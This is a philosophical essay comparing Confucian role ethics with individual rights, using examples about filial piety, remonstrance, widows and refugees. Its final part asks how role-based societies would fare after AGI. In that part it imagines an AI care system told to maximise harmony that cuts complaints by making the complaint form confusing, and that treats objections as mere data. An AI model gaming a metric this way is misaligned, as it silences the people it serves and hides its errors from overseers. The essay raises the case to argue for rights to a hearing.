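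Human rights are harder to fit into a role-based view, because they are supposed to belong to people whatever their job or family. Rozeboom (2022), in *Roles, Rousseau, and Respect for Persons*, suggests basing even the respect we owe everyone on a role. He thinks that to respect persons is to recognise that they have a role in a certain social practice, and that this role gives them authority over their lives as well as responsibilities. The practice helps to control what Rousseau called inflamed amour-propre, roughly a craving for others to think us superior to them. A role that everyone has is much more general than being Samantha's father, but Rosemont relied on something like it when he called us co-members of the human community.

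Some rights fit badly with the claim that we are only our roles. A right to divorce or to leave one's religion allows a person to give up roles she now has. If losing them literally made her someone else, an unhappy wife who asked for a divorce would never enjoy it, because the divorced woman would be a different person. A government could still allow divorce, but the wife's reason for wanting one would make no sense, since she wants a different life for herself.

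Nor does it follow from people being separate selves that they have rights. According to Zhang Xianglong's review (2016) of *Against Individualism*, Rosemont defines individualism as the view that human beings are "altogether distinct from each other" and that we can describe and evaluate them largely in isolation. His list of individualists includes Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. But Bentham called natural rights "nonsense" and thought that people have only the rights that laws give them, and that those laws should serve the general happiness. Two entirely separate people could also get on better if neither mentioned rights. For example, friends who share a flat may be wise not to work out who is entitled to the last of the milk.

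All four combinations are therefore possible, and each has had defenders:

| | Rights are needed | Rights are not needed, or not basic |
|---|---|---|
| **Relationships make up persons, wholly or in part** | Bockover; to some extent the later Rosemont | Rosemont in 1991 |
| **Persons are separate selves** | Locke, Nozick | Bentham |

Bockover says that we can think of ourselves as both "rights-bearing" and "role-bearing", though she claims only that roles are part of us. Rosemont's case is better evidence about whether seeing persons as only their roles would rule out rights, because he changed his view of rights after 1991 but kept his view of persons.

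### What the political argument needs

Ames and Rosemont mainly want to show that people like the carpenter, who would not help pay for the widow's daughter, are mistaken. If he says he is a self-made man, it is enough to point out that other people shaped him, since somebody taught him carpentry. But the widow did not teach him, and he may think he has already repaid the person who did.

If relationships are part of who he is, he has more reason to care how his neighbours are doing, because he loses part of himself when the village community breaks down. Adding that he is *only* his roles would not help, because the girl may have no part in them. Ames and Rosemont would still need the moral commitment to interdependence that Angle asks for in *Role ethics as virtue ethics?*.

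The modest claim that roles are part of us is also enough for many practical purposes. Suppose a council plans to move a woman of eighty to a care home two hundred miles from her friends. If those friendships are part of who she is, she will lose more than her friends' company. Her friends can object on this ground without claiming that she consists only of her relationships.

Rosemont may have had tactical reasons for going further. A review in *Philosophy East and West* (2011) suggests that he thought the United States so pathologically individualistic that it needed an extreme opposite as an antidote. But in a country where families already decide whom their children marry, the same reasoning would favour more individualism.

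In *Some Questions on Confucian Relationality*, Elstein (2024) asks whether the relational view of persons is true or merely a useful way of thinking, and whether we even know that it is useful. Usefulness would be easier to test. Researchers could randomly assign students to a course that presents people as bearers of roles or to one that presents them as autonomous individuals. Some weeks later, they could give each student $20 and measure how much goes to a relative or a stranger. If students who took the course on roles gave more to relatives but less to strangers, Ames and Rosemont should worry, because social justice mostly concerns strangers.

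Researchers can also study how far roles make people who they are by following people through marriage, redundancy and retirement. If Ruth is just as patient five years after she leaves the hospital, she at least did not need the job to stay that way. But no such study can show whether she is more than her roles, because both views are compatible with anything she might do. To settle that, Ames and Rosemont would have to explain who owes the divorced man's $10,000 without appealing to a self that is more than its roles.

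## Criticising, refusing and lacking a role

Other people decided what nurses and mothers should do long before Ruth became either. A society that relies on roles therefore needs a way to tell when a role itself is flawed. Angle raises this problem in *Role Ethics and Criticism* by describing what he calls "simple role ethics", the view that people live a role well by being like others in the same role. On this view, a good father does what other fathers do.

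Under simple role ethics, a gentle father in a town where most fathers beat their sons should beat his son too. A defender might reply that societies with bad parents do not flourish, so bad customs eventually die out. Angle answers that patriarchal customs have lasted a very long time. Calling the parents bad also requires a standard other than what parents do.

Angle does not accuse Ames and Rosemont of holding the simple view, since they say that people who live their roles well bring about growth, harmony and meaning. He doubts that these standards come from the roles. His example is Stan, who domineers over his family, cheats on his wife, flatters his bosses and ignores his neighbours. Stan considers himself a good father and husband because he earns a good salary. If someone told him that his relationships lacked harmony, he could answer that he doesn't care about harmony and only wants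 to keep being a good father. Ames and Rosemont can reply that interdependence is valuable, but Angle then asks whether the standards come from this value rather than from the role.

One commenter compares the standards to an instruction to musicians to play with more energy, which gets more out of the music without bringing in an outside value. Parents can likewise get more or less out of being parents. Another commenter says he learned to value cooperation with colleagues by serving on committees, not from a principle he already held. Ames (2016), in *Theorizing “Person” in Confucian Ethics*, also denies that the standards are independent of roles, and locates them in the quality of relationships and in growth within the role.

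These replies explain well how people acquire standards. But Stan's daughter mainly needs a standard by which he can be wrong even if every father they know behaves the same way.

### What a name requires

When Duke Jing of Qi asks about government in *Analects* 12.11, Confucius tells him to let the ruler be a ruler, the minister a minister, the father a father and the son a son. The duke is delighted and says that if people did not live up to these names, he might not get to eat even if there were grain. Confucians call this idea the rectification of names (zhengming), and Confucius says elsewhere that it would be his first task if he governed the state of Wey.

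Rosemont and Ames read Confucius as telling people that they already know what a good father is and should now be one. The philosopher Ann Pang-White draws a stronger conclusion in a symposium on feminism, *How Would Feminist Concerns Fare in the Debate between Confucian Role Ethics* (Angle, Mattice and colleagues, 2023). She says that abusive or negligent parents forfeit the honour and privileges of the name of parent, so their children may judge how much xiao they still owe.

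Rectifying names works against Stan if he admits that fathers should do more than earn money. His daughter can then criticise him by the standard of a role he claims to value, without persuading him of any theory. But the method holds people to a name without settling what the name ought to mean, so it strengthens bad customs as well as correcting people who fall short of decent ones. In Mencius's time, "let the wife be a wife" would have been a rebuke to a wife who disobeyed.

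### Remonstrance

A child who remonstrates (jian) with a parent appeals to what is right (yi), which is a standard from outside the role. In the fifteenth chapter of the *Classic of Family Reverence* ("Filial Piety in Relation to Reproof" in the Chinese Text Project's English version), Confucius denies that simple obedience is family reverence (xiao). He says that a king with seven ministers who would remonstrate with him could keep his kingdom even if he governed badly, and that a father with such a son would not sink into wrongdoing. A son must therefore object when his father does wrong.

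Xunzi is bolder, saying in the Chinese Text Project's *Way of the Son* that people should follow the Way rather than their ruler, and what is right rather than their father. He says a good son disobeys when obeying would endanger his parents, disgrace them, or make them behave like animals.

All three cases concern the parents' good. Pang-White retells a story with the same concern, in which Confucius scolds Master Zeng for submitting to his father's savage beatings, because a son who stays traps his father in wrongdoing. That is a reason to run away, but the harm to the son is another. If a father takes his daughter out of school and the neighbours all approve, she cannot object that he is disgracing himself in their eyes. She has to rely on Xunzi's general rule, which does not specify what she is owed.

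Sarkissian (2023), in *How Remonstration Fails*, argues that remonstrance is weakest against the parents who most need it. Most early texts ask the child to object gently, and they differ about what comes next:

| Text | What a child does if a parent will not listen |
|---|---|
| *Book of Rites*, "Internal Regulations" | Stays respectful and tries again, without resentment even after a bloody beating |
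| *Elder Dai's Ritual Record* | Goes along as if the parent's plan were the child's own idea |
| *Analects* 4.18 | Stays respectful and, on most scholars' reading, complies |
| *Classic of Family Reverence* | Must object to wrongdoing, though the chapter describes no further step |
| *Xunzi* | Disobeys when obeying would be wrong |

Sarkissian adds that Xunzi had comparatively little influence on later Confucians. He concludes that the tradition plausibly demands objectionable obedience from the children of bad parents, though he grants that its thinkers disagree. His historical argument is persuasive, but modern Confucians are free to follow Xunzi. Even then, Xunzi's son can only refuse to do his own part. If his father goes ahead without him, he has no further recourse through remonstrance.

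### Growth

Ames and Rosemont judge conduct by whether it makes relationships grow. Angle points out that this test covers a person's whole web of relationships, so it can rule out business partners growing closer by cheating everyone else. But a web can also thrive by overburdening one member. Suppose a household of six is affectionate and prosperous because the daughter-in-law gets up at five every morning and never has a day off. The other five flourish, and she may even be proud of how well they all get on.

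Ames and Rosemont could require everyone in the relationship to grow, which would be a much better test. To apply it, though, we would have to ask how the daughter-in-law is doing separately from how the household is doing, and this is close to the individualism they reject.

Ames has conceded part of the point. Pang-White quotes the epilogue to his 2011 book, where he says that Confucians need "more abstract regulative ideals such as courage and justice" to decide whose claims deserve consideration. He adds that a Confucian democracy might need the rule of law and formal institutions to contain the excesses of family feeling. If he is right, roles need to be supplemented by ideals and institutions from outside them.

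### The stolen sheep

In *Analects* 13.18, the governor of She tells Confucius about a man in his village known for being upright, or "true", who reported his own father for taking a sheep. Confucius replies that in his own village, fathers cover for their sons and sons for their fathers, and that being true lies in doing so.

Chinese scholars have argued about this passage for years. Liu Qingping thinks that putting family first leads to corruption. Guo Qiyong, who answers critics of family concealment in *More Than For The Sake of Defense* (2009), holds that people need family feeling before they can learn to care about anyone else. They are not arguing about whether people may help their relatives first. When asked whether he would save his mother or a stranger from drowning, Liu answers in *May We Harm Fellow Humans for the Sake of Kinship Love?* (2009) that he may save either first.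 Harming others for the family's sake, the subject of his title, is harder to defend.

Sarkissian, in *Do filial values corrupt?*, points out that Liu's central claim is empirical, so new readings of the *Analects* cannot refute it. They cannot support it either, so researchers would have to test it by finding out, for example, whether officials who feel strongly obliged to their families hire more unqualified relatives than other officials do.

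Rosemont and Ames say that a shopkeeper may hire his cousin to keep the books, but an official who puts a less competent cousin in charge of the district's accounts does wrong. Role ethics can explain the difference, because the official has a second role with its own duties. It is less clear which role should take priority. Mencius imagines that the father of the sage emperor Shun has killed a man. Shun would let the judge arrest his father, then give up the throne, carry him away in secret and live with him by the sea. Shun at least does not use his office to protect his father. But Liu, whom Rosemont and Ames quote, objects that he "deprived his victim of his right to justice".

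Another defence is that the son stays silent to reform his father. Huang (2017), in *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose His Father Stealing a Sheep*, argues that the word for "upright" here means making the crooked straight. A father is more likely to listen to a son who has not reported him. Rosemont and Ames similarly recommend that the parent of a young shoplifter take the child back to the shop to put things right with the shopkeeper, instead of calling the police.

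This is good advice for parents, who can usually make a child return what she stole. But the son of a sheep thief can't force his father to make amends. Even if the son remonstrates tactfully, his father may have eaten the sheep and refuse to pay for it, which leaves the owner uncompensated.

The owner's claim is against the father, and it does not require the son to report him. A court could hear the owner's complaint and excuse the son from testifying, as many legal systems excuse some close relatives. Some thieves would escape because only their families knew. That may be acceptable when the loss is a sheep, but not when the father is beating the son's little sister, because the son's silence would then protect one member of the family while leaving another in danger.

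### A widow and the norm of chastity

According to Pang-White, the word for chastity, zhen (貞), originally meant being correct and firm, and early texts applied it to both sexes. It occurs 111 times in the main text of the *Book of Changes*, and only five of these passages give advice specifically to women. The meaning narrowed in the first century BCE, when the official Liu Xiang wrote *Biographies of Women*. He used chaste wives as models for ministers, who were supposed to be just as loyal to a declining dynasty. Later manuals, some of them written by women, praised widows who refused to remarry. By the Ming and Qing dynasties, more and more women were mutilating or killing themselves in the name of chastity.

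Suppose a widow of twenty-six wants to remarry and her in-laws forbid it. Rectifying names may only remind her of what people expect of a chaste widow. She can remonstrate, but according to most of the texts she should give way in the end. The test of growth might not help either, since some widows found the role fulfilling. Pang-White replies that such feelings can be misguided, because powerful people design the roles, and that a pure role ethics therefore cannot free women.

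She turns instead to reciprocity (shu), the Confucian golden rule. The reformer Hu Shih argued in 1918 that the obsession with female chastity contradicted this rule, because men demanded fidelity from their wives while visiting brothels and taking concubines. The feminist He Zhen had made the same complaint a decade earlier.

This is a powerful argument from within the tradition, but the widow's father-in-law could answer that if *he* were a widow, he would want to stay faithful. The rule helps her only if he imagines being a widower forbidden to remarry, and he will do this only if he already thinks that men and women should live by the same rules. Pang-White also appeals to moderation, but Sarah Mattice, another contributor, similarly doubts that the Confucian idea of moderation obviously contains equality.

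With a legal right to remarry, the widow would not have to win this argument first. She would also need rights to property and custody if her in-laws could otherwise keep her house and her children.

### An employer who claims to be a parent

The owner of a parcel warehouse tells his staff that he is a father to them. The rectification of names gives them a fairly good way to challenge this claim. A father does not dismiss his children when business is slow, so if the owner dismisses staff when orders fall in January, they can reject the name and the filial loyalty he expects in return. They can say that he is an employer, who owes them wages and a safe building.

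The name an owner uses for himself can affect what his employees think they may do. Sarkissian cites a passage in the *Book of Rites* according to which a minister should confront his ruler and not cover up his faults, but a son should conceal his father's faults and not confront him. If the owner locks the fire exits to prevent theft, by this standard an employee who thinks of him as a ruler should object openly, while one who thinks of him as a father should keep quiet. Chen Duxiu and Wu Yu, two early twentieth-century critics of Confucianism, feared this kind of silence because they thought xiao (filial piety) taught people to be servile towards every authority, not only their parents.

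A right to report the locked exits to an inspector without losing her job protects the employee whichever name is correct. She does not have to prove that the owner is a bad father, and she can remain fond of him.

### Benefactors and beneficiaries

Rosemont objects when translators call the parties to Confucian relationships "superiors" and "inferiors". In his later paper on human rights, he calls them benefactors and beneficiaries, who change places over a lifetime. He was his parents' beneficiary when he was young and their benefactor when they became infirm. He and his friend each help when the other needs it. He thinks these roles are hierarchical but not elitist, since everyone gives in some and receives in others. He adds that this exchange is more important than ever because people now spend more years being cared for in youth and old age.

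This is an attractive account of families and friendships, but some people never exchange roles with each other. A man with a severe disability may need care from birth until death. He may give his parents great joy, but they will never be able to depend on him as he depends on them. The warehouse employee is unlikely ever to employ her boss. A daughter-in-law may eventually become a mother-in-law, but then she commands her son's wife, who owes her nothing for the years she spent obeying her own mother-in-law.

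Rosemont's account also treats benefit and authority as if whoever gives the benefit also holds the authority. An old man whose daughter cooks all his meals has become her beneficiary, but he may still expect her to obey him. A wife who cooks, cleans and nurses her husband's parents is her husband's benefactor for most of the day, while he decides where they live. So people can exchange benefits as Rosemont describes while the same person keeps authority throughout.

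### Whether the view survives without sexism

Rosemont says Confucians can fight sexism, racism and homophobia while keeping their vision "with its integrity basically intact". He holds that people who diminish others diminish themselves. He also says the classical texts condemn despots and abusive parents, though he grants that scholars have not adequately explained why such people became so common in imperial China. Mattice thinks this explicit opposition to oppression may make role ethics particularly valuable to feminists.

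Pang-White wants to keep filial care but divide it fairly. Infant formula lets fathers feed newborns too, for example, so tradition is a poor reason to leave that work to mothers. Angle asks whether even an updated ethics like hers is enough. He cites Subin Lee's 2021 dissertation, which examines South Korea's laws and practices on family violence, abortion and women's poverty. Lee argues that these laws and practices closely resemble what modern Confucian theorists propose, and that they subject women to patriarchal authority for the sake of a supposed common good.

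Rosemont could fairly reply that he never proposed South Korea's policies. His claim is about what a consistent Confucian can believe, whereas Lee's is about what happens when a state pursues such ideals, so both could be right. But if Weatherley is correct that traditional Confucians thought harmony required hierarchy, removing sexism would change more of their vision than Rosemont suggests.

Who revises the roles also matters. Angle reports that in 2017 Ren Jiantao, a fairly liberal Chinese theorist, told him that gender is "not a problem for Confucianism". If the people who revise the roles see nothing to fix, women need some way to compel change. Angle again answers that law should restrain virtue and, in most conflicts, ritual too, so that women can use rights and, when necessary, lawsuits. He admits that he still has to show how this would remain distinctively Confucian, given Confucius's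 dislike of litigation.

### People who have no role here

A newly arrived refugee may know no one in the country. Such a refugee has no role to which the rectification of names could apply, no senior to remonstrate with and no relationship that could grow.

Tiwald considers whether all human beings might still be related in some thinner sense. He suggests that in a relationship we typically care about the particular person, whom nobody else could replace, and share goals with that person partly for their sake. A donor who helps shelter displaced Syrian families does neither. If the donor learned that another charity wasted less, she could reasonably switch to it and shelter different families. Tiwald therefore doubts that relationships alone can explain what we owe to strangers abroad.

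He finds a better basis in the Confucian idea of graded care, that people should care most about their families, less about those more distant, and at least somewhat about everyone. This supports real duties, such as helping to pay for disaster relief and refusing to support regimes that commit atrocities. But it ranks foreigners below fellow citizens, and it protects the refugee because he is human, not because of any role.

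Rosemont would say that people extend what they learn at home, so someone who fully appreciates her own grandmother has come a long way towards appreciating all grandmothers. Many of us probably learn to care about strangers this way, and it may help an elderly refugee. But it will do less for a man of twenty-three without papers who reminds nobody of their own son.

The role of guest might suit him better. In *Analects* 12.2, Confucius tells a disciple to behave in public life as though he were receiving honoured guests. A good host offers food and shelter before he knows much about his visitor. But guests normally wait for an invitation and go home afterwards, while the refugee needs to come in uninvited and stay for as long as his own country is dangerous. A right to apply for asylum fits his situation because he can have it before anyone knows him. It also meets Tiwald's three conditions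 for a right in the full sense, provided officials must respond to his application.

### When nobody enforces the right

Rights, like roles, depend on other people. A refugee's right does him very little good if border guards turn his boat around before he can apply for asylum. The wife of a violent man may also find that her rights depend on others. Rosemont and Ames say that if a relative were abusive, they would call the police only as a last resort. They think creating communities where abuse does not arise might be better than looking for a perfect procedure for retribution afterwards.

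Prevention is better, but it comes too late for a woman whose husband is violent tonight. The police can remove him from the house without punishing him, but only if the officer at the door believes her. If the officer decides that it is a family matter and drives away, her right fails much as remonstrance does, because the person with the power did not listen.

A right does give her more people to turn to than the child who remonstrates has. She can complain to the officer's superior, go to court or find a lawyer, and all of them should ask whether the officer failed to protect her, not whether she has been a good wife. But they may all let her down if they share the officer's view of marriage.

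Roles can help here, because someone has to train the officer and decide what he should be ashamed of. An officer who drives away has failed as a police officer, and his colleagues can tell him so even if none of them has thought about what a right is.

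## Work, care and authority in a role-based society after AGI

Most roles outside the family exist because somebody needs the work done. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work people now do, could remove that need. Machines could also take over much of the care of the old and the running of public services. If a town no longer has police officers, nobody there can be ashamed of failing in that role. Anyone who wants to build a society on roles therefore has to say which ones would be left.

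Helen, who is forty-five, kept the books of small businesses for twenty years, until software took over her last client. Her father has Parkinson's disease and her mother is losing her sight. The town can give them machines that lift, wash, cook and keep watch at night, so they could manage without her. Her only brother lives abroad. Three designs for her society would treat her quite differently:

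| | Roles without rights | Individual rights first | Roles with fallback rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Helen's living** | Comes through her family and through tasks that others value | A payment that she can demand as a citizen | The same payment, plus support for families and neighbours who look after each other |
| **Her parents' care** | Her duty, with machines to help | A service that they can demand, whatever she does | Family and neighbours arrange it, and her parents can demand the service if they don't |
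| **Her complaints** | She appeals to an official's sense of duty | She makes a claim that officials must answer | She talks first, but can make a claim at any time |

Rosemont and Chan wrote about societies that ran on human work, so these designs extrapolate from their views. The first follows Rosemont's 1991 hope for an ethics without the concept of rights, although he later wanted to keep the protections that rights provide. The second is close to what many social democrats want. The third extends Chan's list of fallback rights, which contains no right to an income or to care.

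### Roles that depend on other people's needs

Office work is already becoming harder to enter. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports research by the Burning Glass Institute and a group called RAISE US, which found that the United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would have predicted. The researchers attribute this gap to employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

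This is mostly evidence about people younger than Helen. She has lost a role, but her old clients still greet her in the street and remember what she did for them. A graduate whom no office hires never becomes anyone's colleague. Rosemont's view describes this loss well, since he thought only his students could make his life as a teacher significant. But the figures measure jobs, not roles. The rest of the American economy added 4.4 million jobs while white-collar employment fell by 700,000, and some people who would have worked in offices may be driving vans alongside workmates they like.

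People can also lose unpaid roles. Volunteers "decompile" old video games by reconstructing their source code, which used to take a team several years per game. The website decomp.dev listed these projects and tracked their progress. In October 2026 its administrator, known as Encounter, announced that it would close. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) reports that newcomers were copying unfinished projects and having AI finish them, without helping the people who had started them. Encounter had designed the site to make progress fun when every fraction of a percent took real effort, but now called the result "a hollow numbers game".

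The volunteers were unpaid, so a basic income would not have saved the site. AI did not simply make them redundant, either. In VGC's *One of the biggest game decompilation sites is closing* (2026), Encounter does not consider AI the main problem, and says that people decompile games chiefly to understand how they work. The volunteers can still do that, but they seem to have lost the knowledge that others were waiting for their contribution.

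A rough test of whether a role would survive AGI is whether the people on the other side of it would be just as happy to get the same result from a machine. Helen's clients wanted correct accounts, which software gives them, but her mother wants to hear about Helen's week from Helen. By this test, friends, wedding guests and chess opponents would also keep their roles, as would some paid workers, such as a barber whose customers come partly for the conversation. These preferences can change. Helen's father might come to prefer that a machine wash him, because he is embarrassed when his daughter does it.

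The town could also pay Helen to keep books that the software has already balanced. In *Self-Esteem and Technological Unemployment*, Cordasco and Véliz (2025) argue that shielding people's occupations from AI so that they can go on finding self-esteem and meaning in them would ultimately fail. It would fail Helen because she would know that nobody was going to use her figures.

Confucius sometimes defended a practice after its original purpose had gone. In *Analects* 3.17, his disciple Zigong wants to stop sacrificing a sheep at a monthly ceremony that the rulers of Lu had let lapse. Confucius replies that Zigong cares about the sheep, while he cares about the ritual. The passage does not clearly support keeping people in jobs such as bookkeeping after AGI, because bookkeeping was done to produce accounts, whereas the ceremony was for the people who took part in it and the ancestors they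 honoured. Keeping the sheep also made the ceremony easier to revive.

Helen would be better off in a choir than in the padded job, even though anyone can hear the same music sung better on a recording. The other altos rely on her to hold their part and will notice if she misses a rehearsal. Nobody would notice if she stopped doing the padded job, which is why it fails as a role. So a role that people keep up for its own sake can still be a role, as long as what others do depends on what the person in it does.

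Helen has still lost something. Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, criticises the common reply that people can find the goods of work elsewhere for overlooking how embedded these goods are. Helen knew which baker was close to bankruptcy because she had done his accounts for years, and she once warned him in time. That knowledge does not carry over to her choir.

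Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on the economy, wants governments to aim for full employment rather than rely on cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that he would spend some of the gains from AI on new jobs in care, education and public services. This would suit the years when people still do such work better than machines. After AGI, it would give Helen a real role only where someone prefers a human to do the work.

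### Care that parents could get elsewhere

In *Analects* 2.8, Confucius says that xiao takes more than doing the chores and serving one's elders first. The hard part, he says, is the expression on one's face. If he is right, a machine could do the chores without replacing what matters most.

In *How Confucian Communism Can (and Should) Inform Human-Machine Interaction*, Daniel Bell (2026) argues that Confucians will welcome robot carers if the machines let old and disabled people spend more time with those they love. He says the same about self-driving cars, because a family can talk while the car drives.

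Much depends on whether Helen spends the time she saves with her parents. She now spends thirty hours a week on them, twenty-four of those on lifting, washing and laundry. If machines do all that and she spends ten of the saved hours playing cards with her mother, her parents get sixteen hours of her company instead of six. If she spends none of the saved hours with them, they see her for six hours a week instead of thirty. They also talk during the chores, and her father says most while she is shaving him.

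One of Rosemont's reasons for thinking that Confucianism suits the modern world is that people now spend more years depending on each other's care. Machine care would weaken this reason. AGI would make Helen's parents less dependent on her and more dependent on whoever runs the machines. She would no longer be their benefactor in the practical sense. This could improve their relationship, since they would know that she visits because she wants to.

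Now a friend asks Helen to spend two years helping to restore a theatre in Lisbon. In a society of roles without rights, her parents might approve. But if they and the neighbours think that a daughter belongs at home, she can only try to persuade them, and since her living comes through the family, she may not be able to afford to go without their approval.

If individual rights come first, Helen can leave and her parents still get their machines, but they may be very lonely, and nobody is responsible for noticing. If rights are a fallback, the family would talk before anyone invoked one, and the town might pay for Helen's trips home and for a neighbour to spend afternoons with her parents. Helen could still leave if they disagreed. This is the most attractive of the three arrangements, but only if the visits happen. If the town cuts that budget, her parents' life will be much the same as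 if individual rights came first.

### Who owns the machines

Rosemont's conflict between one person's freedom and another's welfare depends on how much of one person's time it takes to provide another with schools and medicines. For the widow's daughter, they cost $18,000 a year, or two weeks' work from each of the other nine households in the village. If software teaches her and a machine diagnoses her illnesses for $900 a year in total, each household pays $100, or about half a day's work, and the carpenter can hardly say that this ruins his plans.

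But AGI would also take away the carpenter's income. If machines now produce goods worth $2 million a year in the village, at a running cost of $200,000, and one household owns them all, the other nine earn nothing. Giving each of the nine the $50,000 that a working household used to earn would cost $450,000, a quarter of the owner's $1.8 million profit. The carpenter had to work for two weeks to pay the old tax, but the owner can pay this one without working any longer and still keep $1.35 million.

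The philosopher Robert Nozick compared taxes on earnings to forced labour. The comparison is much weaker when machines do the work. An owner who saved for years to buy the machines could still say that the tax takes the product of his past work, but grandchildren who inherited them could not.

The owner can still object that the tax violates his right to property. Americans have long treated this as a civil right, and Rosemont quotes Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart, who in 1972 called the rights to liberty and property interdependent. Rosemont replies that property is a set of relations between owners and other people with respect to things. On that view, the village has to decide what the owner may exclude his neighbours from, and can do so without deciding whether persons are individuals or roles.

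AGI therefore removes much of the conflict that Rosemont described, but it could make his opponents harder to defeat. The carpenter's neighbours had some influence over him because he needed them as customers and workmates, whereas the owner of the machines may not need anyone. *The Future of Work and Capital (2025)* models an economy in which AGI can stand in for human workers. Wages fall further when the substitution is easier, and as AGI capital accumulates, an extra hour of human work may add almost nothing to output. People would then need income from another source, such as a basic income or a tax on AGI, but the model does not explain why the owners would agree to pay for it.

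A basic income could also leave the owners in charge. In the Taipei Times (2025), Lu Chien-yi, a researcher at Taiwan's Academia Sinica, accepts that governments must meet basic needs but warns that the kind of basic income technology tycoons favour would be used to justify extreme concentrations of wealth. She judges the idea partly by its supporters, which is weak evidence, but the village example supports her concern. After the tax, the owner still has twenty-seven times as much as anyone else, and he alone decides what the machines make. If the ten households owned the machines jointly, each would receive $180,000 and help decide what they make.

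Confucian texts give some support to sharing wealth. In *Analects* 16.1, Confucius says that rulers should worry less about poverty than about uneven distribution. Mencius thought that most people cannot keep a steady heart without a steady livelihood. A share in the machines could give people that livelihood without a job.

A different passage, in book 3B of the *Mencius*, could be used against Helen. Mencius is arguing with a man who doubts that scholars deserve their keep. He asks whether the man feeds people for their intentions or their contributions. The man says intentions, and Mencius asks whether he would feed a workman who broke his tiles and scrawled on his walls in the hope of earning a meal. The man has to admit that he feeds people for what they contribute. Mencius counts being a good son and preserving the teachings of the ancient kings as contributions, so an official who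 followed him could well pay Helen for looking after her parents, but might stop when she left for Lisbon.

A right to an income would protect her from this judgement. Chan relied on Confucian reasons for feeding people instead of such a right, and those reasons would remain after AGI. But rulers would lose a selfish reason to feed people, since they would no longer need well-fed workers and taxpayers. Fallback rights after AGI should therefore include a right to an income.

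Who receives the money also matters. If the village pays each household its $180,000, Helen's share may arrive in her father's account. That is fine while they get on, but if they quarrel, she needs to be able to leave with her share. Even a society that organises care around families therefore has a good reason to pay people individually.

### Complaints that count only as data

An AI system that runs a town's care services might decide that Helen's father no longer needs his Tuesday nurse, because a bedside machine measures his tremor more accurately. When Helen objects, the system records a fall in the family's satisfaction and sends her a kind message about a support group. Tiwald's principal treated his pupils' protests the same way, as information about how they felt.

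The system may be right about the nurse. Unlike any principal, it can read every message it receives and compare Helen's father with thousands of similar patients. If the system nearly always gives people what they ought to have, it is fair to ask why Helen should also be able to claim it.

Tiwald says that claiming gives people a kind of sovereignty when those in charge misjudge what they deserve. Someone who reports that she is suffering for lack of health care gives officials information, but if she says that she has a right to better care and that they must help to provide it, she puts a demand on them. An official who ignores both her need and her claim fails her twice. For Helen, this means somebody would have to say whether her father is entitled to the nurse, give reasons, and let a different person or system review the answer.

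This matters even if errors are rare. If the system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 99 per cent of them right, it wrongs 1,000 families. If each of those families rates the service three points lower, out of ten, than it otherwise would, the average rating falls by only 0.03, which an official watching the figures would never notice. If families can demand an answer, officials learn of the mistakes one at a time. Many who complain will be wrong, but if 5,000 families ask for a review and each review costs $200, the total is $1 million, or $10 for every decision the system makes.

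Tiwald gives an example that counts against letting the care system make claims for people whenever it judges that they have been wronged. If ordinary people had a right to religious freedom but only the king could invoke it for them, he says, there would be no point in their having it. The care system would be in the king's position, since the families who most need to complain are those whose cases it has misjudged.

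*Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, offers a more promising arrangement in its proposal for "intelligent contracts" between people and artificial superintelligence. Software would watch for ethical friction, suspend any conflict it found and refer it to people, who would make the final decision. This would help Helen if the software recognised her message as a conflict. If it classified the message as grief, nobody would deliberate about it, so she also needs the power to start the process herself.

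Matters could get worse if the mayor told the system to maximise harmony. It would need a way to measure harmony, and complaints are easy to count. When the town closes a day centre where old people met, 400 families complain. Reopening the centre would cost $600,000 and satisfy all of them, at $1,500 per complaint. Making the complaints form longer and more confusing would cost $5,000 and put off 300 of them, at about $17 each. A system that looks for the cheapest way to reduce complaints will change the form. Nobody has ordered it to silence anyone, and the mayor may sincerely believe that the town is more harmonious.

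A better measure would only partly solve the problem. The mayor could reward the system for changing its decisions after people object, since Yanzi thought a good minister's criticism should improve the duke's plans. But the system could earn this reward by announcing absurd plans and withdrawing them as soon as anyone protested. Giving complaints more weight in the score would also fall short, because a large enough gain elsewhere could always outweigh one family's hearing.

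Nozick called rights "side constraints", meaning limits on how anyone may pursue a goal, whatever they would gain by crossing them. If Helen had a right to a hearing, the system could try to make the town more harmonious in any way that did not keep her from a reviewer.

In a society without rights, Helen would have to rely on remonstrance. A son who remonstrates with his father can appeal to his father's love for him and sense of shame. Helen has no reason to think that the care system feels either, so she would have to find the official who supervises it. Even if he wants to do the right thing, he may know only what he learns from the system.

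### Who assigns the roles

A society that depends on roles has to find one for everybody. Families and employers have done most of this, but after AGI a town might use an AI system to match people with roles, such as reading with children or organising the spring festival. The system would learn from records of who had done what before.

The Korean philosopher Heisook Kim (2025), in *Philosophizing in the Era of AI*, warns that systems trained on historical data have carried old discrimination into policing, hiring and lending. In Helen's town, the records show that daughters looked after their parents more often than sons did, so the system suggests that Helen stay at home and gives her brother no duties. After two years she is very good at caring for her parents, and the system records this as a success.

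Kim quotes the mathematician Cathy O'Neil on the same kind of loop in criminal justice. A model rates a man as likely to reoffend, partly because he is unemployed and comes from a neighbourhood where many of his friends have been in trouble with the law. He gets a longer sentence because of his score, spends more years among criminals, and comes out with a record that makes it hard to find a job. If he then commits another crime, the model appears to have been right. A role-based society should worry about this more than most, because it holds that people become who they are through their roles.

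Some people will have few roles to begin with. Helen's neighbour is twenty-four, his parents are dead, and no employer has ever hired him. Mencius praised King Wen, a founder of the Zhou dynasty, for attending first to widows, widowers, orphans and old people without children, because they had no one to turn to. So early Confucians noticed people without families, but they could assume that a healthy young man would find work in the fields or a workshop.

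Without rights, the neighbour has to take whatever role the town offers, since his living depends on it. If individual rights come first, he has enough money but may go weeks without anyone expecting him anywhere. Under the third design, the town pays him and keeps inviting him, perhaps to help run the festival. He can say no without losing his income, so if he accepts, the other organisers have some reason to think he wants to be there.

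### Whether Confucian societies are better prepared

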